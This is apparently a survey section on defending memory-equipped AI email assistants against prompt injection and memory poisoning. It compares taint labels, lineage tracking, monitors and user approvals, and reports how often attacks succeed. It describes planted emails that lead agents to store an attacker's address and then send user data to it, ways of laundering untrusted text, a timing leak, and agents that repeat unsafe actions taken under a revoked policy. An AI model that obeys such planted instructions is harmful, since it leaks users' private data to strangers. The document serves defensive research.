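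### Someone who files and someone who replies

Which rule reduces task success less depends on what the user does most. Suppose one person mostly uses the assistant to save information while going through the inbox, and another mostly uses it to answer mail. The weights below are invented, and the success rates are Gemini's from the previous table.

| Type of task | Share of the filer's tasks | Share of the replier's tasks |
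|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 35% | 10% |
| Save a fact in a session that has read the inbox | 50% | 10% |
| Send a dictated reply | 10% | 45% |
| Reply using a fact from an untainted session | 0% | 20% |
| Reply using a fact saved after reading the inbox | 5% | 15% |
| **Completed under the write ban** | **45%** | **75%** |
| **Completed under the labelled send ban** | **85%** | **40%** |

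Under the write ban, the filer keeps the 35% of tasks that only recall something and the 10% that send a dictated reply, which makes 45%. The send ban blocks the dictated replies but restores the 50% that save facts, for a total of 85%. With retrieval memory, five of the seven types have the same success rate under both rules, so the comparison reduces to

send ban − write ban = share of saving tasks − share of dictated replies

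This gives +40 percentage points for the filer and −35 for the replier.

Piet and colleagues looked for data on how people divide their time between such tasks and found none. Companies that sell email assistants don't publish it. The researchers considered combining the mix of questions in a memory benchmark with a finding that people reply to about 38% of business emails, but decided that neither was a sound basis for weights, so they made up three profiles, which were recall-focused, balanced and email-heavy.

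These profiles are little help in choosing between the two rules, because each gives saving and dictated replies nearly the same weight. In the email-heavy profile both have a weight of 15%, so with Gemini and retrieval memory the two rules tie at about 72%. In the other two profiles, they differ by at most two points. The profiles also apply only to email assistants. A coding agent writes files constantly and rarely sends messages, so a write ban would probably block far more of its work than a send ban.

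### Newer models

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini are no longer current models. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark on seven others to compare its defences with their own memory system. With retrieval memory and no defence, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases against Kimi-K2.5 and 20% against GPT-5.4. It never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 with any kind of memory. Those two results cover only the emails tested, and a longer search might find others that work.

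Utility changed much less. With retrieval memory, four of the seven models had the same mean utility, 67%, under the write ban as under the send ban.

Leong's tests in October 2026 covered 29 hosted models, including some newer ones. The tests made storing the attacker's address easier than Piet and colleagues' tests did, because the user asked the agent to find compliance rules and save them. Leong recorded separately whether the agent stored the address and whether it later sent anything there. Gemini 3.7 Flash never stored the address in ten runs. GPT-5.6-sol stored it in 33 of 40 runs, often adding that someone should verify the rule before using it.

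Neither GPT-5.6-sol nor GPT-5.4 sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs after storing the address, but the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 sent data to the attacker in all 20 runs and GPT-5.6-sol did so in five of 20. A model that has stored a bad instruction without acting on it may still act on it when given a different task.

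### A tool that didn't report its reads

When Jiang and colleagues reran the benchmark, the labelled send ban did not stop every attack. With GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with the explicit list and two of 20 with Mem0. They traced these leaks to a mistake in the benchmark's code, which kept two records of whether a session was tainted. The mail search tool updated one record, but the sending tool checked the other, so the assistant could read a stranger's message and still send email. It is unclear from the logs whether stored memories or freshly read mail caused the four leaks. Either way, the proof is unaffected, because it assumes that every read of the inbox taints the session.

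The same mistake may have made the send ban look less harmful to utility than it is. To reply to an email with a fact from an earlier session, the assistant has to read the inbox and then send, which rule 4 forbids. Piet and colleagues expected the send ban to block these replies, yet Gemini completed all of them with retrieval memory. If the assistant found the emails by searching, the mistake would explain why. Correcting the code would then reduce the completion rate for these tasks to zero as well, and the send ban's mean utility with retrieval memory would fall from 71% to 56%. The replier in the example would complete only 20% of tasks.

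## Keeping the untrusted label on stored notes

The labelled send ban protects Alice only while every note that a stranger influenced keeps its label. The software can easily label Monday's summary as untrusted, because it can detect that the assistant has just read the inbox. The label is harder to keep over the following weeks, when the assistant may rewrite the summary, combine it with other notes or pass it to another agent.

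### What the label has to survive

A summary's text doesn't reliably show where its content came from, so the software has to give the summary the untrusted label if anything the model read had that label.

A note merged from a trusted note and an untrusted one should be labelled untrusted. Mem0 can lose this label when it merges notes, so Louck kept the labels in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. In 96 attack runs on six models, the attack succeeded half the time with no defence and never when a monitor enforced the labels in that record.

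Deleting the source can also destroy the label. If Alice's note contains only a link to the stranger's email and she deletes the email, the software can no longer look up who wrote it. The software should therefore store a copy of the label in the note itself and keep a record that the email existed.

When an agent copies a note to another agent, the label has to be copied too. The receiving software must check that nobody has altered the label, and then enforce it. Louck's work does not cover memory that several agents share.

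### One mixed note, three sizes of label

Suppose one of Alice's notes records that she prefers morning meetings and gives a web address for registering at a conference. Alice stated the preference herself, but the address, which is genuine, came from a stranger's email. In a later session, the assistant reads the note, and Alice then makes three requests. The table shows what the monitor does if it attaches the untrusted label to the whole session, to the note, or only to the claim about the address.

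| Alice's request | What it uses from the note | Session label | Note label | Claim label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a supplier that an invoice has been paid | Nothing | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Propose a morning meeting to a colleague | Her preference | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Open the registration page | The stranger's address | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

All three requests are legitimate, so every "Blocked" is a mistake. The session label causes three mistakes, the note label two and the claim label one. Even the claim label blocks the registration page, because the software can't distinguish a genuine address from a trap. Only a decision to trust the address, such as Alice's approval, would let the assistant open it.

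Narrower labels make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the monitor has to work out which notes or claims a call depends on. Suppose the stranger's email had also led the assistant to record that suppliers need Alice's account number with every payment notice. The assistant might then add the number to its message to the supplier. The recipient came from Alice's contacts and the number from her profile, so a monitor that checks only where the arguments came from would find nothing untrusted. With a session label, the monitor would block the message without having to work out what caused it.

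*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from whatever influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without being valid evidence for it. A security label has to follow influence, which is harder to trace than copied text.

### MemLineage: signed notes with a derivation history

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a memory system that records the ancestry of every note. It uses four levels of trust: 0 for trusted content, 1 for content derived from trusted sources, 2 for content derived from untrusted sources and 3 for external content. With Alice's notes, it would work like this:

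1. **The stranger's email arrives.** The software stores it at level 3.
2. **The assistant writes the summary.** The software lists the stored items that were in the context as the summary's "parents". It gives each parent a weight from 0 to 1 for its influence on the new text.
3. **The software computes the label.** The summary takes the least trusted level among its strong parents, meaning those whose weight exceeds a threshold τ.
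4. **The software signs the record.** A cryptographic signature covers the text, the writer, the label, the parents and the weights. Anyone who changes the label without the signing key makes the signature invalid. The software also adds a fingerprint of the record to a log that can only grow.
5. **The assistant reads the summary on Thursday.** The software checks the signature and shows the label with the text. Before a sensitive call, a monitor checks whether an untrusted note supplied an important argument, such as the recipient.

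In symbols, the label of a new note c is

label(c) = max { label(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

where w(p, c) is the weight of parent p. If no parent exceeds the threshold, the label is 0, so the software treats the note as trusted.

The signature alone would not protect Alice. It proves that her assistant wrote the summary but doesn't show that the content came from a stranger. In scripted tests of three memory attacks, signatures by themselves stopped one, while MemLineage stopped all three. The scripts fixed the agent's actions in advance, so these results confirm that the rules work as intended but don't show how often real attacks would fail.

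Tests with live models were small. In a two-session task with gpt-5.3-codex, the agent made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking attacks from AgentDojo against an agent they had deliberately made gullible. All six succeeded without a defence and none with MemLineage, but these were single-session attacks, and the test itself specified which sources to trust.

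The weights are the weakest part of the design. The simplest method gives every item in the context a weight of 1, so no recorded parent drops out. A more selective method has a second language model judge how much each item influenced the note. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose score for the k-th rewriting is

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The scores for the first five rewrites are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. With τ at 0.5, it disappears at the third. Raising the threshold weakens the protection because more parents fall below it.

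An attacker could also lower a parent's weight by manipulating the judge, which has to read the attacker's text to score it. Ouyang and Hou put that text inside a data structure and instruct the judge to treat it only as data. They acknowledge that some risk remains.

The label also disappears if the software fails to record a parent. Unless a program lists a note's parents itself, MemLineage takes them from the most recent retrieval. If an assistant retrieves a stranger's page, then Alice's contacts, and then writes a note, the note could have only the contacts as parents, even though the page is still in the context. A strict setting refuses sensitive actions that rely on a note with no recorded parents, but it wouldn't catch this case because the contacts are recorded as parents. In Ouyang and Hou's analysis, the setting also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly.

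Writing a signed entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, far less than a call to a language model, so speed is not an obstacle. Sharing notes between agents on different computers would need more work, because MemLineage keeps its list of valid signing keys on one machine and Ouyang and Hou did not test the system across several machines.

### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the fact

A finished session offers more evidence than a monitor has before a call. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, use this evidence in NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that looks for outside influence on an agent's past actions. It works in four steps:

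1. While the agent runs, the software records reads from outside sources, memory writes, retrievals and sensitive calls in a graph. It saves the graph and the labels between sessions.
2. After the run, the software uses the graph to find every outside source that could have reached each sensitive call.
3. It looks for content from those sources in the call's arguments. The tests look for a unique marker that the software had added to the source, for shared text and for similar meaning. A final test compares the arguments with small pieces of a long source.
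4. If these tests find nothing, a language model judges whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

The shared-text test could link Thursday's email to the stranger because the recipient's address appeared in Monday's message. The final step is for cases like the supplier's payment notice, where the stranger's text changed what the assistant did but none of it appeared in the tool call.

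Cai and colleagues built a test set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside content reached or influenced a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini and counted a flow as detected if the tool flagged it in at least three runs. They compared NeuroTaint with a FIDES-based baseline.

| Measure | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, of 200 | 187 | 108 |
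| Harmless scenarios flagged, of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Flows between sessions or agents found, of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flows that changed a decision without leaving content in the call, of 40 | 37 | 17 |

The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the test measures what NeuroTaint was built to do. FIDES is designed to treat a call after an untrusted read as suspect, even if the call is harmless. Its labels last for only one session, which explains its poor result across sessions. The baseline flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a problem in how the test applied it there.

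Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that models had paraphrased several times. MemLineage's judge also has trouble with this kind of repeated rewriting. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which a harmless output only shared a topic with an outside source. Alice's notes often cover the same topics as her mail, so she could expect many false alarms.

The test settings may also have kept false alarms down. Cai and colleagues state that "safe-control policies" used a similarity threshold of 0.95, while ordinary comparisons used 0.60. If those policies applied to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint had an advantage it would lack in real use, because nobody knows beforehand which sessions are harmless.

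NeuroTaint can't stop Thursday's email, because it examines the log only after the assistant has sent the email. It could still show Alice that Monday's message was the cause, so she wouldn't blame the model and would know not to leave the note in place. The audit depends on intact labels, and Ouyang and Hou observe that NeuroTaint doesn't sign them. An attacker who could write directly to the storage could change the labels.

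### Fixing authority by origin

Louck's monitor decides what a memory may authorise at the moment the software saves it. The decision depends on how the content arrived, not on what it contains:

1. The software records whether the content came from the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an outside source.
2. Anything derived from outside content stays untrusted. This covers the agent's summaries and the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.
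3. When the agent requests a consequential action, the monitor checks the value that matters most, such as the recipient of an email. If an untrusted memory supplied that value, the monitor refuses unless two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

On Thursday, the monitor would block an email to the stranger's address but allow the message to the supplier, provided the supplier's address came from Alice's contacts.

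Louck compared the monitor with three other types of defence on eight models. The laundering figures below are averages over the three methods described earlier: the agent's own summaries, trusted tools that repeat outside content, and several planted messages that agree with each other.

| Defence | Basis for trusting a stored memory | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
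|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trusts everything | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scoring | The text looks harmless, or at least two memories agree | 0% | 68% |
| Capability or information-flow control | Assumes that all stored memory is clean | 84% | 68% |
| Lineage | No surviving link to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
| Louck's monitor | Recorded origin, including the origins of its sources | 0% | 0% |

Trust scoring was based only on the text, so it failed the same way as the text filters described earlier. This is the fairest of the comparisons.

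The row for capability or information-flow control is much less informative, because this baseline put no label on recalled memories and so matched the unprotected agent on every measure. Leaving recalled memories unlabelled describes FIDES reasonably well, but the 68% applies only to software that discards its labels between sessions. It isn't evidence against information-flow control that saves them, as the labelled send ban does.

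The lineage baseline recorded links between memories, but the simulated summaries broke those links, and the baseline treated any memory without a link as trusted. In a follow-up test on three models, it let through 78% of attacks that used summaries and 74% of those that used a trusted tool. It stopped all the attacks that used planted agreement, because the links to the planted messages survived.

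Louck then changed the baseline to refuse memories without a clear link to a trusted source. Attacks through summaries fell to zero, but attacks through trusted tools stayed at 74%. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

This comparison gave the monitor information that the lineage baseline lacked. To label a summary as untrusted, the monitor has to know which sources the agent used, and the link would have recorded those sources if it had not been broken. MemLineage can keep the link by giving every item in the context a weight of 1, provided the software records every read. The 47% therefore shows the danger of losing the history, but not that Louck's monitor would outperform a lineage system that keeps it. Louck argues that a lineage system that carried origins forward in this way would be a version of the same monitor.

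In another experiment, the lineage baseline flagged a value only if it conflicted with a trusted registry. It let through 78% of reproduced Trojan Hippo attacks, the same share as with no defence. MemLineage, as Ouyang and Hou describe it, does not use this rule and would have labelled the attacker's email as external.

A more substantial difference is that the monitor treats a trusted tool's output as untrusted if its input was untrusted. This rule wouldn't catch the internal search tool described earlier, which can return a customer's support ticket in reply to a harmless query. The designer has to leave such tools off the monitor's list of trusted tools.

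Louck also checked the rules with a program that explores every possible state of a small formal model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Untrusted content did not authorise an action without the required confirmation in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. The result assumes that the software records every origin correctly, and Louck extends it to larger systems partly by a hand-written argument.

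In use, the monitor also has to identify which memory supplied a value, but the main benchmark gave it the correct origin of every memory. In a supporting study, the software matched text instead, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the matching by disguising the value. The 100% score for legitimate work covers only actions that trusted sources had confirmed. The monitor sends every other legitimate action based on outside content to the user for approval.

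### When nearly every note becomes untrusted

Labels that are never removed cause a problem because they spread through Alice's storage. Under the labelled send ban, every note that a session saves after recalling an untrusted one is untrusted too.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. Let p be the share of notes that are untrusted, and suppose that each session recalls eight notes at random before saving a new one. The share of new notes that are untrusted is

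p′ = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

If the share starts at 1% and each generation of notes is based only on the one before, it rises to 8%, then 47%, then 99%. Real retrieval is not random, and Alice can save clean notes in sessions that recall nothing untrusted, so the growth would be less regular. But p′ is greater than p whenever p is between 0 and 1, so under this rule the share never falls. Eventually, almost any use of her notes would make her assistant lose its outbound tools for the rest of the session.

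One response is to keep notes from untainted sessions in one store and all other notes in an untrusted store, which the assistant searches only when a task needs it. Routine work then stays untainted. However, Alice's own preferences end up in the untrusted store whenever she mentions them after the assistant has read her mail. On Thursday, the assistant would either miss Monday's summary or open the untrusted store and lose its email tool.

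The extreme version of this is to cut off stored memory altogether. In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, doing so stopped all three attacks but also made all four ordinary tasks fail.

Another option is for the software to delete untrusted notes after a set period, such as 30 days. It has to delete the whole note, because if it removed only the label, it would treat an attacker's content as trusted after that period. Notes derived from an untrusted note also need to keep its expiry date. Otherwise, the assistant could summarise the note on the 29th day and keep the untrusted claim for another month. The drawback is that the software also deletes useful facts, such as a supplier's correct new address.

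Expiry works only if the software enforces it each time the agent reads. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this with Mem0, which can keep an outdated fact and mark it with an expiry date. By default, Mem0 filtered out expired facts, and agents took no unsafe actions in 810 trials. When the researchers changed one retrieval setting so that Mem0 returned expired facts, agents took the unsafe action in 42% of trials.

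The third reply is to use narrower labels. Ouyang and Hou compared a rule that taints the whole context with one that checks the source of each important argument. The whole-context rule blocked all 13 of the legitimate actions they tested in which trusted and untrusted information appeared together. The narrower rule let nine go ahead, in some cases by replacing the attacker's value with one from a trusted source, and blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

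That test gave the monitor the correct source of each argument. Real software often has to infer the source, and if it misses an influence, it drops a label that should have stayed. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work by Siddiqui and others that passes on labels only from inputs estimated to have influenced the model's output. This reduces the spread of labels but makes safety depend on the estimate. Such estimates can miss an influence after repeated paraphrasing, as NeuroTaint's did.

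For Alice, a combination is probably most practical. The software can store her direct statements separately, label claims individually where it can trace their source, and label the whole note where it can't. If it can't determine what an outbound call depends on, it can use the session label.

### Why deleting the original note is not enough

Suppose Alice discovers the stranger's arrangement and deletes Monday's note. The assistant may already have saved another note on Thursday, recording that it had sent her account number to the usual address. That note came from the assistant's own action and can influence the next session without any link to Monday's note.

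Shen and colleagues measured this effect with policies that a company had withdrawn. In one scenario, an old policy allowed a single reviewer to approve a software release, and a newer policy forbade it. Many memory systems mark the old policy as revoked but keep it. The policies were the company's own records, not text planted by an attacker, so the study tests how an outdated instruction persists in memory but not how it gets there.

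In one experiment, agents had simulated tools for running commands, reading files and sending data. When the revoked policy could still be retrieved, the first agent used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked an ordinary question, repeated the action in 42 of those 62 runs.

Shen and colleagues attribute this to the journal, but the second agent could still retrieve the old policy. When they filtered out revoked records, the second agent repeated the action in 13 of 62 runs (21%), which is a better measure of the journal's own effect. With the same filter and no earlier journal, the first agents used a dangerous tool in only 2% of their runs. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because in all 62 runs an agent had already behaved unsafely.

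Another experiment provides stronger evidence. After an agent had made an unsafe decision, the researchers saved that decision directly as a current record in Graphiti, a memory system that keeps revoked facts. They then had three more agents in turn handle related tasks, with revoked records filtered out:

| Record of the first agent's decision | Unsafe: next agent | Unsafe: second agent after | Unsafe: third agent after |
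|---|---|---|---|
| Saved directly | 71.6% | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Passed through Graphiti's normal processing | 7.5% | 7.8% | 12.8% |

In the main experiment, where agents saved nothing, the same filter had reduced unsafe actions to zero. It failed here because the journal was a new record that nobody had revoked. Normal processing lowered the rates mainly because Graphiti discarded most of the journals. It kept 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. The next agent acted unsafely in 19 of the 22 runs where a journal remained active.

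A second agent that reads the same storage is not a reliable check either. Shen and colleagues had one agent act and another independently state what the policy required. When revoked records were still retrievable, the reviewer also chose the unsafe action in 96% of the runs where the first agent had. Without the journal, the figure was 82%, so the old policy caused most of the agreement and the journal added to it.

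To clean up properly, the software has to follow the derivation links forward from the stranger's email. It should quarantine every note it reaches, including journals of actions those notes caused. The software can rebuild any part of a quarantined note that came from Alice, provided it kept her original statement.

MemLineage records the links needed to find and remove derived notes. When someone deletes a note, MemLineage adds a signed deletion marker to its log and keeps the original entry. But Ouyang and Hou's recovery tests cover repairing tool calls, not removing derived notes. The weights given to links also affect which notes are removed. Counting every item in the context as a parent may remove many harmless notes, while keeping only strong links may leave behind a paraphrase that can start the problem again.

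Every agent that reads the storage also has to respect the quarantine. Shen and colleagues found that Zep, another memory system, internally marked some outdated facts as revoked but did not show the mark to the applications using Zep, so they could not use it to filter those facts out.

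## Approvals that make untrusted data trusted

Because the "untrusted" label spreads through Alice's notes, she sometimes has to mark a useful fact as trusted, such as the address of the conference registration page. If she does this carelessly, she turns a stranger's text into trusted data, which is what an attacker wants.

### Three different decisions

Alice could endorse the note, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. She could approve a single call, which changes no labels. She could also declassify some of her data, which lets someone read data that they could not read before. The table shows the effects under FIDES's policies, which let the assistant send data if its context is trusted or if every recipient may already read the data.

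| Alice's decision | What changes | What the assistant may do afterwards | What a stranger gains if she is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse the note | The note's label, from U to T | Read the note and still make any call, including sending her account number to someone new | Control over those calls |
| Approve opening the registration page | No label | Open that page once | One request to the address she saw |
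| Declassify her account number to a supplier | The number's readers, from {Alice} to {Alice, supplier} | Send the supplier the number, even after reading untrusted mail | The ability to trigger that disclosure, but only to the supplier |

Endorsement is the broadest decision because it covers everything in the note. Suppose the note also contains the stranger's arrangement for sending out Alice's account number. If she endorses the whole note to get the conference address, the context stays trusted and the monitor allows the theft without prompting her again.

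The effect can also outlast the session. A later session that reads an endorsed note still counts as trusted, so the software labels any notes that session writes as trusted too, and the stranger's claim may end up in several of them. To prevent this, the software can keep the note's original label in storage and record the endorsement separately, along with the purpose it covers.

Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of their system because whether Alice should release private information depends heavily on the situation. They preferred to ask about each call.

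### Approving a tool or an exact call

An approval protects Alice only if it fixes what the assistant may send. Dongol demonstrates this with two versions of a mail assistant that repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply from Alice and sends it. In Tool Approval, her approval lets the next email through, whatever it contains. In Call Approval, the monitor stores the exact reply and allows only an email that matches it. In both versions a stranger's email asks for private data, and the model obeys just after Alice has approved her reply:

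| Request | Tool Approval | Call Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Send the stranger her private data | Allowed, which uses up the approval | Denied |
| Send the reply that Alice approved | Denied | Allowed |

Like the one-email limit described earlier, Tool Approval fails because whichever call comes first uses up the permission. Dongol proves that under Call Approval, the assistant eventually sends every reply Alice approved and nothing else. The proof covers any injected instruction to send email, as long as the model doesn't obey such instructions forever.

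The guarantee applies to the content and order of the messages but not to their timing. If the private data is identical to the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply leaves one step early. An attacker who can time the steps learns that the private data matches the reply.

Such a coincidence is unlikely, but an attacker could exploit the timing without it, because Dongol's model lets an injected call depend on anything in the agent's memory. The injection could make the agent send Alice's approved reply immediately if the first digit of her account number is even, and otherwise request an email that the monitor will refuse. Each reply would then reveal one bit. Sending approved messages only at fixed times would make this much harder.

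### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

Approving exact calls is safer than approving tools, but the user has to answer more questions. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call. The user has to approve all ten calls if the agent reads the email as untrusted text, but if the user first endorses the email as trusted, the agent can complete them without asking again.

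Endorsing the email requires fewer approvals because it makes the whole email trusted. If an attacker had slipped an eleventh item into the list, the agent would carry it out with the rest, whereas separate approvals would give the user a chance to notice it.

PRUDENTIA, their extension of FIDES, lets the model choose between these options. The model can see the policies and the label of its own context. Before it opens a variable that holds untrusted text, it must explain why it needs the text and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. If any of those calls needs a trusted context, it can ask the user to endorse the text. Otherwise it can read the text without asking, because tainting the context won't block any of the planned calls. The software still decides which calls require approval, so an injection can't persuade the agent to skip it.

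Kolluri and colleagues measured how much human attention each design needs. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of calls that break a policy and therefore need a person's decision. Their two measures are

load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over the tasks the agent completed

TCR@k = the share of all tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k

TCR@0 is the completion rate when the agent is not allowed to ask questions. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared this rate for protected agents with the completion rate of unprotected agents that faced no limits. Part of the apparent loss of utility therefore came from forbidding the protected agents to ask questions.

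On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, a basic agent that asked about every consequential call needed an average of 48.2 interventions to finish the benchmark. Adding labels and policies reduced this to 32.4 without reducing the number of tasks completed. FIDES needed 18.8 and PRUDENTIA about 17, so PRUDENTIA improved only slightly on FIDES with this model.

The larger gain came with o4-mini, where PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions and FIDES 36.8, a factor of 1.9. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%. Only interventions in completed tasks are counted, but a difference of two or three tasks can't explain the reduction. Most of the benefit of choosing between endorsement and approval came in tasks where the agent had to read untrusted text to know what to do. PRUDENTIA reduced interventions in those tasks by a factor of up to 2.5.

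The second benchmark, WASP, tests browser agents on simulated versions of the code-hosting site GitLab and the discussion site Reddit. Kolluri and colleagues ran 84 test cases with each of four models. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. With every model, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack, asked for no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent.

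WASP doesn't test endorsement, though, because its user tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, and the agent never needs to read the untrusted text to do them. Neither benchmark involved real users. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every legitimate call and stop every malicious one.

### PerMIT: untrusted memory behind handles

PerMIT, the memory system that Jiang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to stored notes. As in the Dual LLM pattern, only a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. The planning model receives an opaque handle, a placeholder that reveals nothing about the text behind it. Suppose a supplier's email contained a new phone number, and Alice asks the assistant to send the number to her accountant, whose address she types:

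1. The quarantined model searches the untrusted notes, and the software gives the planning model a handle. The planning model would receive the same handle if the search had found nothing.
2. The planning model requests an email to the accountant with the handle as its body.
3. The software shows Alice the exact text behind the handle, the text's source and her original request.
4. If she accepts, the software creates a trusted copy of that text for use with the email tool and sends the message. The original stays untrusted. If she refuses, nothing leaves.

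If the search had returned the stranger's arrangement instead, Alice would have seen a paragraph about her account number where she expected a phone number. The planning model couldn't have followed the arrangement because it wouldn't have read it.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers tools that the designer has marked as sensitive. Every argument that reaches such a tool is either something the user typed or something the user confirmed, character for character, for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs ρ₁ and ρ₂ that have the same typed input, random choices and schedule but may have completely different untrusted memories:

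DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⇒ B(ρ₁) = B(ρ₂)

DT is the record of everything the software displayed at confirmations and of the decisions made there. B is the planning model's behaviour, including its tool calls. Whenever DT is the same, B is the same, so untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what the user was shown.

The proof checker Lean verified both theorems for runs of any length and for any planning model. The theorems don't establish that the displayed text is harmless, and Action Integrity assumes that whoever accepts a value intends to authorise it for that tool. Both theorems apply to a formal model of the software, so a coding mistake like the one Jiang and colleagues found in the Trojan Hippo benchmark could still break the guarantee in practice.

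Once Alice confirms some text for any purpose, the planning model can read it and, by default, pass it to any tool that is not marked as sensitive. Her designer would therefore have to mark fetch_url as sensitive.

No Trojan Hippo attack succeeded when a language model made the confirmation decisions. This is weak evidence that the checking works, because even when the software accepted everything, only 10% of attacks succeeded with two of the four main models and none with the other two. When each of the four models checked its own confirmations, it also wrongly refused between 9% and 14% of them.

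### Confirmations from a community

PerMIT can also reuse other people's confirmations. Once enough different users (ten in the main setting) have confirmed a shared entry for the same tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed" and later users can use it without a prompt. One rejection freezes this process and flags the entry. The next eligible users who need the entry then act as a panel of up to 31. Twenty acceptances clear the entry, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared memory.

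Jiang and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the chance that a poisoned entry gets through. Their example assumes that each honest reviewer catches poison 60% of the time and that attackers control two identities. Without a dispute, the other eight reviewers must all miss the poison:

(1 − 0.6)⁸ ≈ 0.07%

The panel adds about 0.83%, for a total limit of 0.9% per attempt. Requiring more confirmations barely lowers the total, because most of the risk comes from the panel. The risk is higher if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely if they all rely on the same model.

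In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing reduced the number of approvals required from each user by an average of 2.36, or 38%. Jiang and colleagues also had communities of AI agents build shared memories and submitted 12 direct injections, none of which became community-confirmed. The estimate depends mainly on how often reviewers notice a problem, which was assumed to be 60% of the time.

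### How often people catch an attack

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. In August 2026 the company made an automatic classifier the default on most Claude Code plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, since most of the requests were probably safe.

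In a more informative test, reported by the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while its classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, but the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

Judging by these figures, asking fewer questions helps but isn't enough. If Alice reviewed requests as the testers did, halving the number of prompts might keep her catch rate closer to 17% than to 5%, but she would still miss most attacks. The estimate for community confirmation would also be much worse if each reviewer caught only 13.6% of poisoned entries, because the chance of all eight honest reviewers missing one would be 0.864⁸, or about 31%. This is only an illustration, since reviewing shell commands is a different task from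 reviewing notes.

Fatigue also leads people to stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

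Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the system trusts. Software shouldn't infer trust from repeated approvals either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

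### Approving the right call for the wrong reason

Even an attentive person can approve a data theft if the approval prompt leaves out what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice data into report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

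They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
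| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to Call Approval. Dongol's theorem guarantees that the assistant sends exactly what the user approved, but reviewers who saw the exact arguments still approved 43% of unsafe requests.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the effect of organising it better is less certain. After adjustment, linked history reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. The volunteers made only a dozen decisions, so these errors came more from misunderstanding than from fatigue.

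Stored notes make such misunderstandings more likely, because Alice may see a summary instead of the original email. Xu and colleagues found that models often rewrite outside content as the user's own established habit. If the prompt shows only a note like this, Alice may approve it because it looks like a record of her own practice, and the system then treats the outside content as trusted.

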